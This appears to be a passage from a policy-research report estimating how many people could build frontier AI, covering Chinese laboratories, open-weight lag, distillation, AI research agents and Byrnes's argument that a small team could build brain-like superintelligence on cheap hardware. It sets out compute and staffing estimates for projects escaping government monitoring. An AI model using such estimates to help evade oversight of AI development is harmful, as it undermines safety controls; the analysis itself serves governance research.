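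By September 2022 at least 13 models were comparable to GPT-3. Companies had made most of them, sometimes with universities or public funding, and probably no university or volunteer group had made one alone. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, came closest. It trained a model with 20 billion parameters using about 9.3 × 10²² operations, compared with about 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. In March 2022, weeks after EleutherAI released its model, DeepMind published a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. Under that rule, about 1.05 × 10²³ operations would have been enough to equal GPT-3, and EleutherAI had used nearly 90 per cent of that. EleutherAI had mostly lacked knowledge of the rule and a large enough dataset.

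Some simple arithmetic shows how money could substitute for skill at that scale. At 2022 cloud prices, GPT-3's operations would have cost about $0.82 million on chips that always ran at their full rated speed. The real bill also depends on waste:

bill = ideal cost × (all compute used ÷ compute in the final run) × price discount ÷ (share of rated speed achieved)

An expert team that runs its chips at half their rated speed, spends as much on trials as on the final run, and owns its hardware, at 30 per cent of the rental price, would pay 0.82 × 2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or about $1 million. A less experienced team that reaches 30 per cent of the rated speed, spends four times as much on trials as on the final run, and rents at a 37 per cent discount would pay 0.82 × 5 × 0.63 ÷ 0.3, or about $8.6 million. Owning the chips accounts for a factor of about two, and skill for the remaining factor of about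 four. Many organisations can afford to waste a few million dollars, but hardly any can afford to pay four times as much for a run that costs hundreds of millions.

GPT-3 is therefore weak evidence that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. It is also limited as evidence against such a barrier, because Google, DeepMind and Meta were not really newcomers. They already employed hundreds of machine-learning researchers, so their speed shows how fast able people can move to a new kind of model when they have chips.

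### Newcomers in China

Chinese laboratories are a better test, because most of their staff never worked at an American one. More than half of DeepSeek's authors had spent their whole recorded careers in China. In December 2024, its V3 model scored 94.1 on a composite of benchmarks compiled by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, scored 95.5. In a similar comparison, Meta's Llama 2, the leading open-weight model of 2023, had scored 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

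Companies outside the AI industry have also built fairly good language models from scratch, which Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) consider more common in China than elsewhere. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, they mention that Meituan, best known for food delivery, has developed a model with 560 billion parameters. Such quick progress suggests that people can learn the skill without working beside people from OpenAI or Google.

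These companies may still have relied on apprenticeship. Microsoft has trained researchers in Beijing for decades, and Huawei and Baidu both developed models of roughly GPT-3's size in 2021. Someone who joined DeepSeek in 2023 could have learned from colleagues with several years of experience, all of it acquired in China. Tacit knowledge may matter a great deal, but by 2023 people in more than one country had it.

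Groups can also work backwards from a published result. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1. DeepSeek's model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and a very rough guess for o1 is ten times as many.

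### How far behind open-weight models are

The performance of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, helps track how well developers behind the frontier are doing. Epoch AI finds, using its own capability index, that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores is about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

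That figure may understate the followers' lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. If the same pattern holds in late 2026, the real lag could be twice that measured on public tests. Closed laboratories also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so comparisons of released models miss them.

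Yet even a lag of ten months would be poor evidence that the followers lack skill. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute has about as much as they had 17 months ago (log 10 ÷ log 5 is about 1.4 years). The followers are less far behind than that, partly because they use methods discovered since then, their own or others', and applying those methods well takes skill.

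A less flattering reason is distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Only about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to another model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of distilling from its model Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from conversations with it. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into models from Alibaba's Qwen family, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a difficult mathematics test and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9, compared with 79.8 for R1.

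Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but does not close it. If it reduces the gap by a factor of three, the remaining gap is about 3.3 times, equivalent to nine months of growth in compute instead of 17. So a good part of the followers' success could come from copying leading models. Distillation replaces the work of discovering how to produce good answers, but the distilling team still has to run its own clusters and usually its own reinforcement learning. It also can't take anyone past the frontier, so a prohibited project trying to build something more capable than any existing model would have to do without it.

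*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes the long-term path of these models as depending more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to pay for the next model. An open-weight developer that falls behind may therefore have run out of money, even if its staff are as capable as before.

### Interns and graduates

According to an argument that circulated in July 2026, Chinese laboratories give interns real work on their models and have therefore produced far more people who can train language models than American laboratories have. No public count of these interns exists, so the claim is unproved, but job advertisements allow a partial check.

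Wu and colleagues at Epoch AI collected job advertisements from six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (now Z.ai), ByteDance and Alibaba. The technical posts required 1.6 years of experience on average, while those at leading American laboratories required 5.5. The Chinese average is low partly because posts aimed at students were counted as requiring no experience. Among advertisements that state a figure, it rises to 3.4 years, still well below the American average. Nearly a fifth of the open engineering posts were campus vacancies, and ByteDance runs a recruitment programme, Top Seed, for students and recent graduates.

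American employers may have legal reasons to avoid such programmes, and their high pay lets them insist on people who have already proved themselves elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, the American figure is about twice as high.

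These findings fit the claim but fall far short of establishing it. They show that Chinese laboratories are willing to hire beginners, but not how many beginners work on training runs or how much they learn from them. Some interns presumably label data, test products or clean up code instead.

Press reports of a boom in Chinese AI hiring don't settle the matter either. Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026) reports, citing the job site Maimai, that AI posts made up 26.2 per cent of openings at "new economy" companies in early 2026, up from 2.3 per cent a year before. Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Vie for AI Interns* adds that the number of AI posts rose about twelvefold. But if the number rose twelvefold and the share rose more than elevenfold, the total number of openings hardly changed. Companies may have created hundreds of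 thousands of new AI jobs while cutting almost as many others, but they probably also relabelled many ordinary jobs, since they now expect staff of all kinds to use AI tools.

Yicai Global reports that ByteDance expects to offer permanent jobs to more than half of its interns, so a large minority will leave. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten laboratories each put 200 interns a year on model training and kept half of them. Each year, a thousand people with some experience would leave and drop out of any register based on current staff. Within a few years the register would omit thousands of people, compared with a worldwide pool of 5,000 to 13,000 contributors. A government would need the real intern and retention figures before it could accept or reject the claim.

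The supply of graduates is unlikely to limit how many people learn to build frontier AI. One country awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020, as noted earlier. If one in a thousand of those graduates had the aptitude and interest, there would be 1,700 candidates a year. Places to learn are scarcer. If 8,000 contributors each trained one newcomer every two years, the newcomers did the same, and nobody left, the pool would reach 27,000 in three years. Laboratories could hardly give all those people enough compute to practise with, so controls on chips would also slow the growth in the number of people who know how to use them.

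### AI systems as researchers

Until recently, a laboratory that lacked skilled people had to hire or train them. Now it can also use AI models for some of the work, most obviously programming. But running a good training effort also takes what researchers call taste, the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Much of the tacit knowledge in AI development is taste.

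*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the experimental part of taste on eight new research tasks, such as selecting pre-training data and predicting human preferences. To exclude programming skill from the comparison, the researcher, human or AI, only described experiments in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time within a 120-hour limit.

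Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, to attempt the tasks under the same conditions. The experts could not use AI to plan or interpret experiments, but they had the same programmer. At least two experts attempted each task, and models are compared with the best attempt. A model's score is the compute the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours of compute and the model needed 20, the model scores 2.

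Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably beats the best expert, though the margin is uncertain. It refused one of the eight tasks, which made almost no difference to the result. GPT-4 scored 0.03. Opus 5.5's attempts cost an average of $282 each, while the experts' cost $9,123, mostly in wages. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

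The final quality of the models' work has improved much more slowly. On this measure, which ignores the compute used, the best models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress within an attempt usually slows down. When the last small improvement takes an expert 20 hours, a model with a slightly better approach can save most of that time without finishing far ahead.

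The result may also not carry over to a frontier laboratory, for two reasons. A full attempt on one H100 takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, while training Grok 4 took nearly ten million times as many. The tasks came with a quick, reliable way to score each attempt, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, two older Claude models lost half or more of their efficiency, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

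The models were also weaker at the kind of judgement that is hard to learn from documents. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The K2 Team's decision about batch size, described earlier, depended on differences of about 1 per cent. A researcher who can't tell such a difference from noise will sometimes choose wrongly and carry the mistake into the full-scale training run.

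None of the 540 official model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent combined known components, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe and 8 per cent modified a component. A contributor to a training effort may not need to invent anything, and a small prohibited project that follows published methods may need even less originality.

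*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well AI agents choose what to work on by comparing more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that human researchers in four areas of computer science went on to publish in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching the papers. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers would take than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers chose. Because the test measures agreement with human researchers, it would count a proposal better than any of theirs as a failure. Researchers also disagree with one another about which proposals are good. In Anthropic's test of judgement about AI safety proposals, the company estimates that experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

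### What the laboratories report

TasteVal measures models on small tasks, while the laboratories can observe what happens in their actual research. The laboratories disagree with one another, and sometimes a single laboratory's statements conflict. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI tools automate some parts of the work, but people remain involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

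The tools may have improved between the two statements, but probably not enough in a month or two to explain the contrast. The occasions also differed. A company has reason to sound enthusiastic in an interview about new products. The safety report is the more careful document, and because it assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, the company has reason to be cautious about claiming acceleration there.

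An outside assessment of Anthropic found a larger effect. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, staffing and compute, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the increase. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

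The companies' own measures of activity are less useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Progress hasn't increased as much as code output, because METR would have noticed an eightfold rise. OpenAI's researchers doubled their spending on its coding agent every month for a time. In an interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI warns that some of that increase may reflect a switch from ChatGPT, which the figures didn't include. He doesn't regard the published data as strong evidence that AI research is about to become self-sustaining.

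### Fewer people needed, or more people able

AI tools could shrink the team that a project needs, enlarge the pool of people able to join one, or do both. OpenAI and Anthropic have hired thousands of people while their tools improved, but this doesn't rule out smaller teams, because the two companies are racing each other and use whatever labour they save to go faster. A project with a fixed goal, such as matching an existing model, could keep the same pace with fewer people.

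On METR's central estimate, AI provides 80 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress, which makes progress 1.8 times as fast. If a laboratory's progress is proportional to its research staff, it could then keep up its old pace with 44 per cent fewer people. If progress rises only with the square root of staff, because people get in one another's way and compete for chips, the tools are equivalent to having 3.2 times as many people, and the laboratory could manage with 69 per cent fewer. A core of 48, the median for the laboratories that name one, would shrink to between 15 and 27. This takes METR's estimate at face value and assumes that the tools save the same share of people in every role, which is doubtful for the people who make the main decisions.

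DeepMind's finding that people remain involved doesn't contradict this, because people can remain involved while spending much less time on the work. An engineer is involved in a change whether they spend five minutes approving it or a week working on it. If people were still involved in every change but spent a tenth as long on each, a company could make the same changes with 90 per cent less engineering labour.

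The evidence that AI tools enlarge the pool is more direct. All 24 experts in TasteVal did AI research without writing any code, because a model wrote it for them. A physicist or statistician with good judgement about experiments could presumably do the same, even with little experience of machine-learning software. Jaffe and Sherburn's results for Opus 5.5 suggest that even someone with weak experimental judgement might be able to do it, at least on small tasks, since the model can design the experiments too. The person would still have to choose the goal, find the chips and notice when the model drew false conclusions from its own work.

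Running large clusters remains the main exception. These tests don't show that an AI agent can keep 100,000 chips working together for three months, or that someone without experience could supervise an agent doing so. People who can run such clusters are still scarce, and most of them work at the companies that own them. Their experience would be much less valuable if frontier training came to need only a few hundred chips.

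A company can refuse to sell its models to a prohibited project, but the project could use open-weight models instead. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's knowledge. If TasteVal scores double every three months, an open-weight model four months behind Opus 5.5 would score about 0.9, nearly as high as the best human expert. Open-weight models may lag further behind in research than on general benchmarks, but even with a ten-month lag, they would match Opus 5.5 within a year of its release.

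## The argument that brain-inspired AI would need few people and little hardware

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, disputes an assumption behind every count so far, that frontier AI will go on needing enormous clusters and people who can run them. Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AGI, which he regards as a threat and hopes nobody builds soon. He expects a small group, using hardware that almost anyone can buy, to develop a new kind of learning algorithm into superintelligence within two years of its first impressive results. He guesses that this is 5 to 25 years away.

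### Four premises

Byrnes first argues that the brain proves a better algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans invented farming, science and computers. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet written as code.

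The brain's efficiency is hard to dispute, but its simplicity is more doubtful. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the genome has room for, say, 20 separate innovations, each of which could be hard to find. Another quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets, in which case there may be no great discovery left to make.

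The second premise is that language models will never become superintelligent. Byrnes thinks they get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the limit of what people already know but not far past it. His suggested test of general intelligence is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He states this premise as a belief and doesn't argue for it in the essay.

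Third, a small group could make the breakthrough. Byrnes thinks progress now depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results freely. Getting from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 required huge data centres and many new experts in dividing work among chips. He expects the next kind of AI to need neither.

The last premise is that little work separates a weak version from a very powerful one. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years, compared with the millions he finds in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. Thirty person-years spread over two years is 15 people, less than a third of the median core team of 48 at today's laboratories. He reasons that a brain-like system could not simply copy human competence and would have to work things out for itself, so anything that stopped it from surpassing people would probably also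 have stopped it from catching up with them. If its developers got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works in detail.

Those 30 person-years do not include finding the algorithm. Byrnes expects that to be hard, and notes that decades of work and billions of dollars have not achieved it. His argument therefore implies a long search by many scattered researchers, followed by a short final stage that a few of them could complete.

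### From synapses to a gaming card

The hardware estimate comes from an earlier essay, Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal, or spike, 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes a second. If a computer needs one arithmetic operation to do the work of each spike, 10¹⁴ operations a second should be enough. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ a second.

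The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Byrnes took his method from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who allowed for up to 10¹⁵ synapses and 1 to 100 operations per spike. Carlsmith's highest values give 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would require about 1,200 of the same cards. Byrnes chose lower values because he considers 10¹⁴ a better count of synapses, and because one account of cortical neurons reduces much of their work to simple logic.

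He also considers 10¹⁴ an upper bound, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip without simulating neurons. He guesses that this would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 100, but admits that he doesn't justify the number. As an example, he cites a program that tried to reproduce a 1990 Nintendo console perfectly and struggled to run on a 3-gigahertz PC. Less exact programs had run the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs, at less than a hundredth of the clock speed. But the programmers who wrote them could find out how the console worked, and nobody yet knows how the cortex works.

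Byrnes gives 75 per cent odds that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The odds are for three years after the method for building such an AGI becomes widely known, so they are weak evidence of how much hardware the first one would use.

Brains and graphics cards also handle memory differently. A graphics chip can perform about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, whereas synapses both store information and compute with it. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which an RTX 4090 could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. That much information would not fit in the card's memory,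 and the card could read it only ten times a second. Byrnes did not change his odds. He had already argued that each thought draws on only a small part of what a person remembers.

Others think memory raises the requirement a great deal. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI hardware, estimates that training an AGI would take around 1,000 graphics chips. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* said that matching the brain's signalling would take 5,000, but the figure came from an OpenAI model and the commenter had not checked it. The calculation assumes that each Nvidia H100 can pass 2 × 10¹¹ signals a second, which implies 10¹⁵ a second for the brain. With Byrnes's count of spikes, the same method gives 50 to 500 chips. A requirement of hundreds or thousands of chips would rule out someone working in a basement, but not a medium-sized company or a well-funded university. It would still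 be a small fraction of the 160,000 chips needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

### Running, training and discovery

Running an AGI on one card would not by itself put AGI within a small group's reach, because someone has to train the system first. Byrnes compares training to raising a child. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a 20-year childhood would take about 6 × 10²² operations, which is roughly 1/300 of the computation used to train GPT-4 and 1/8,000 of that used to train Grok 4.

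For language models, by contrast, Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, that training takes several hundred million times as much compute as running the trained model for a year. If the ratio were 300 million for a system that runs on 10¹⁴ operations a second, training it would take about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times as many as training Grok 4 took. Training therefore takes little compute only if the system learns as efficiently as a person does. Byrnes doubts that a need for more compute would limit AGI to a few groups for long, because he expects the trained parameters to leak eventually. Anyone who obtained them could adapt the system with far less compute.

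Even 6 × 10²² operations would take 24 years on a single RTX 4090. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, ten chips would need about six months for that many operations. They could finish in two weeks only if the true requirement is at least 13 times below his upper bound. He thinks this is likely, but mainly because of savings he has guessed.

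Discovery could cost much more than a single successful run, because most attempts will fail. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, puts a human lifetime of learning at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. He estimated that that much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 in 2030. A thousand full-sized failures at the 2025 price would cost $200 million, which a large AI company could easily afford but a university group could not. So a small group would have to rely on toy models to identify promising ideas.

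Small models would have been a poor guide to which innovations improved language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Small experiments testing the main innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Some of the most important changes, including the switch to the transformer, help more as models grow, so a researcher with a few chips would have seen only a small part of their value. Epoch AI likewise notes that the most useful innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale.

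Byrnes replies that the algorithm he expects would need little compute even at full size, so researchers could test it quickly and cheaply. That would be true of the finished algorithm, but a version missing one essential part might do badly on any amount of hardware, and its inventors could abandon it without knowing how close they were.

### Why nobody has found it

With so much money at stake, someone should have found a far better algorithm by now, if one exists. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom improve suddenly because of an idea that people could have had years earlier. He gives exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a baseball bat with a new shape that caught on in 2025, but none of these had thousands of well-paid specialists looking for it. His better evidence is the cortex, which does things that no program based on a published theory can yet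 reproduce.

Byrnes's premise that a small group will build general AI first has less support. One commenter wrote that it rested only on his intuition, whereas he gave some justification for his claims about efficiency. Low hardware costs would let a small group compete, but large companies could use the same cheap methods and run many more experiments.

Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He would raise the figure slightly out of respect for people who disagree. But this event is much narrower than what matters for estimating how many people could build frontier AI. A team of 15 that used 500 chips and took a year would fall outside his definition, yet a government relying on lists of laboratory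 staff could still miss it.

### Whether progress would be gradual

Greenblatt's main objection is that weak versions of a technology normally come before good ones. Developers would probably combine an early brain-like algorithm with language models and run it on the largest clusters available. He expects someone to automate much of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. The first people to use the algorithm would then mostly be those who build frontier models now.

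Byrnes thinks adding imitation would interfere with learning. A person who hears a remark they don't understand asks about it, and would learn less if they reflexively repeated it. To the objection that the brain may depend on 20 separate innovations, he answers that an AI missing any essential one would not yet do anything impressive. Most of the difficult discoveries would therefore come before the short final stage.

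Both men appeal to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes concludes from it that reaching the level of a skilled human is hard and going beyond it is easy. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled Go player to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If training to the skilled level cost $200,000, training to the higher level would cost $6 million to $60 million, which many companies could pay. But if the first competent version already needed a large cluster, almost no one could afford 30 to 300 times as much compute.

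The history of language models might show whether a new kind of AI needs years of small improvements. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, concludes that the core learning algorithm of language models has become only about ten times more efficient since the transformer. Using only part of a model for each token accounts for a factor of two or three, and five other well-known changes together account for a factor of less than 1.5. Byrnes guesses that all the remaining changes account for another factor of two.

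Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. In his rough breakdown, cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software better fitted to the chips 2.5, and better data 8. He argues that brain-like AGI would have no equivalent of the data improvements because it would not depend on human text.

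Byrnes has never trained a language model and presents these figures as guesses. He also calls the comparison weak evidence about brain-like AGI, which is a different kind of AI. But if he is right about language models, thousands of specialists have added surprisingly little to the learning algorithm. Much of their effort has gone into data, post-training and running large clusters efficiently, and brain-like AGI might need far less of each.

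### What language models had done by late 2026

Byrnes's essay used the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, to show that an answer can stay hidden for a long time and still be simple. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. An attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*). A shorter proof may exist, but the first one is certainly not simple.

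The proof is a bigger problem for the second premise. Byrnes had described existing human knowledge as the natural ceiling for models that learn by imitation, but a language model helped find a proof that no human had found in 167 years. At least in mathematics, the ceiling is higher than he thought. He had also predicted that language models would remain research aids, comparable to a search engine or a programming library. That looks wrong now that Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than the best human experts on small research tasks.

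Mathematics suits these models unusually well because a computer can check each answer and reward the model for correct ones, whereas a company founder gets slow, ambiguous and expensive feedback. Byrnes could therefore still be right that language models lack something needed for long, open-ended projects, but he has less reason for confidence than he had in 2025.

If he is wrong, the case for a small team might still hold, because language models might discover the brain-like algorithm themselves. Byrnes said he wasn't sure he cared about this possibility, since the dangerous period would begin once the algorithm existed, whoever had found it. But it would affect a count of the people involved, because the search would probably move to the companies with the strongest models, and it would need fewer human researchers and less expertise in neuroscience.

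### What follows for the number of people

If the whole argument holds, fewer people would be needed, and more would be able to do the work. Nobody could list the people with the decisive skill before the discovery, because nobody would know what that skill was. After the discovery, about 15 people could complete the final stage, and none of them would need experience with large clusters. A register of the 5,000 to 13,000 contributors at today's laboratories might not include any of them.

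Byrnes expects that once the method is public, tens of thousands of "actors" around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. An actor could be one person or a whole company. If 20,000 actors each had five capable people, the pool would be 100,000 people, about eight times the highest estimate of today's contributors. If the actors had equal shares, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration would be 0.00005, compared with about 0.09 now. Only secrecy could keep the pool small, and researchers in this area normally publish.

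If instead only the efficiency claim holds, so that algorithms needing much less compute exist but have many parts and waste compute in their first versions, the first project to succeed would probably be at a large laboratory. It would need a staff much like today's, perhaps with some neuroscientists. More people could copy its result as the compute required fell.

How fast compute needs fall is uncertain even for current methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, while an older study of pre-training found a factor of three. Two years of progress would cut the 160,000 chips needed for a run of Grok 4's size to about 18,000 if the yearly factor is three, 625 if it is 16 and 44 if it is 60. A project with 18,000 chips still needs experienced cluster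 engineers, but many of the tens of thousands of potential entrants could probably run one with 44.

These rates apply to catching up with models that already exist. Some of the improvement comes from distillation, which can't take anyone past the frontier. So the number of people able to advance the frontier could stay about the same while many more become able to reproduce what the leaders did a year or two earlier.

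Algorithms might keep becoming more efficient even if the number of researchers were limited. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements give larger gains as compute grows. A laboratory could therefore become more efficient by adding chips and using methods it already had, even if it hired nobody new.

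## How many neuroscientists and other outsiders could join

Nearly all the people in the earlier counts already work in machine learning or at companies that train models. Brain-like AGI could bring in people from other fields, especially neuroscience. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, Byrnes discusses why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. If they are, a government that monitored only AI laboratories could miss the most important researchers.

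Far fewer neuroscientists could join an AI project than the size of the field suggests, because many of them spend their days on surgery, microscopes and cell cultures and have never trained a neural network.

### Counting neuroscientists

Nobody keeps a worldwide register of neuroscientists. The closest substitute is attendance at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, an American body with many foreign members. The society's *SfN Council Renews Partnerships, Renames Committee* reports that 21,093 people attended in 2025, 27 per cent of them from outside the United States. Its *Neuroscience 2021 Demographic Breakdown*, which despite its title covers the 2019 meeting, lists 20,875 members among 22,568 registrants. Some members miss the meeting every year, so the society must have had more than 20,875 members. Membership has recently fallen a little, according to the society's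 *Annual Report FY 2025* (2025).

Much larger figures exist, but they are hard to use. The Society for Neuroscience's *Join Us in San Diego for Neuroscience 2025!* mentions nearly half a million neuroscientists who have presented work at the meeting, a total that includes people who have since retired, died or changed careers. The search engine Scinapse lists 5.2 million authors under neuroscience, which probably includes doctors and anyone else named on even one relevant paper.

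Doctorates are a better guide to how many people have serious training. American universities awarded 1,238 in neuroscience in 2024, up from 1,013 in 2021, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*. The average from 2021 to 2024 was 1,157 a year. At that rate, about 34,700 people would earn one over 30 years, roughly the length of a career. Earlier classes were probably smaller, which would make this figure too high, but it also leaves out people who came to neuroscience from physics, psychology or engineering.

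Estimating the number of neuroscientists worldwide requires the American share, for which there is only indirect evidence. People from the United States made up 73 per cent of the 2025 meeting, but that share was probably raised by its location in San Diego. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research output by country, finds an American author on only 17 per cent of English-language articles about AI and neuroscience from 2019 to 2024, compared with 24 per cent for India. Dividing the American total of 34,700 by these two American shares gives 48,000 and 204,000 neuroscientists worldwide. 100,000 is a reasonable starting point because it is about twice the lower estimate and half the higher one.

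### The computational minority

Computational neuroscience, which builds mathematical models of how brains work, is the part of neuroscience closest to machine learning. The Society for Neuroscience's *Why You Should Exhibit*, a page for prospective exhibitors, reports a survey of people at the 2023 meeting. Of the roughly 20,600 who named their type of employer, 4,509 (about 22 per cent) chose computational neuroscience and modelling as an area of interest. Among registrants in 2019, the share was 18 per cent.

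Those shares overstate the number of specialists, because people could choose several areas and picked 3.7 on average. Computational neuroscience received only 6 per cent of all choices. Attendance at specialist conferences also suggests that few people specialise in the field. The main conference, Computational and Systems Neuroscience (COSYNE), draws just over 1,000 researchers a year, about 5 per cent of attendance at the society's meeting. A smaller one, Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN), received 103 full papers and 508 short abstracts in 2025. If each had a different lead author, that is about 600 people, many of whom probably also go to COSYNE.

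The computational share may be rising. In 2019, 21 per cent of the society's graduate-student and postdoctoral members chose the subject, compared with 16 per cent of full members. Neuroscientists surveyed for *The State of Neuroscience* (2025), a report by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, named it among the fastest-growing areas. Many also said that training in computation, data science and statistics would need to expand, which suggests that plenty of today's neuroscientists have too little of it.

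### Which skills carry over

Some neuroscientists already train neural networks in their research, though usually very small ones. *The evolving landscape of neuroscience*, a single-author paper, sorted 25 years of the field's literature into 175 research topics and trained every network on one GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, an old gaming card. The main network had about 700,000 parameters, judging by the sizes of its layers. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, more than 50,000 times as many.

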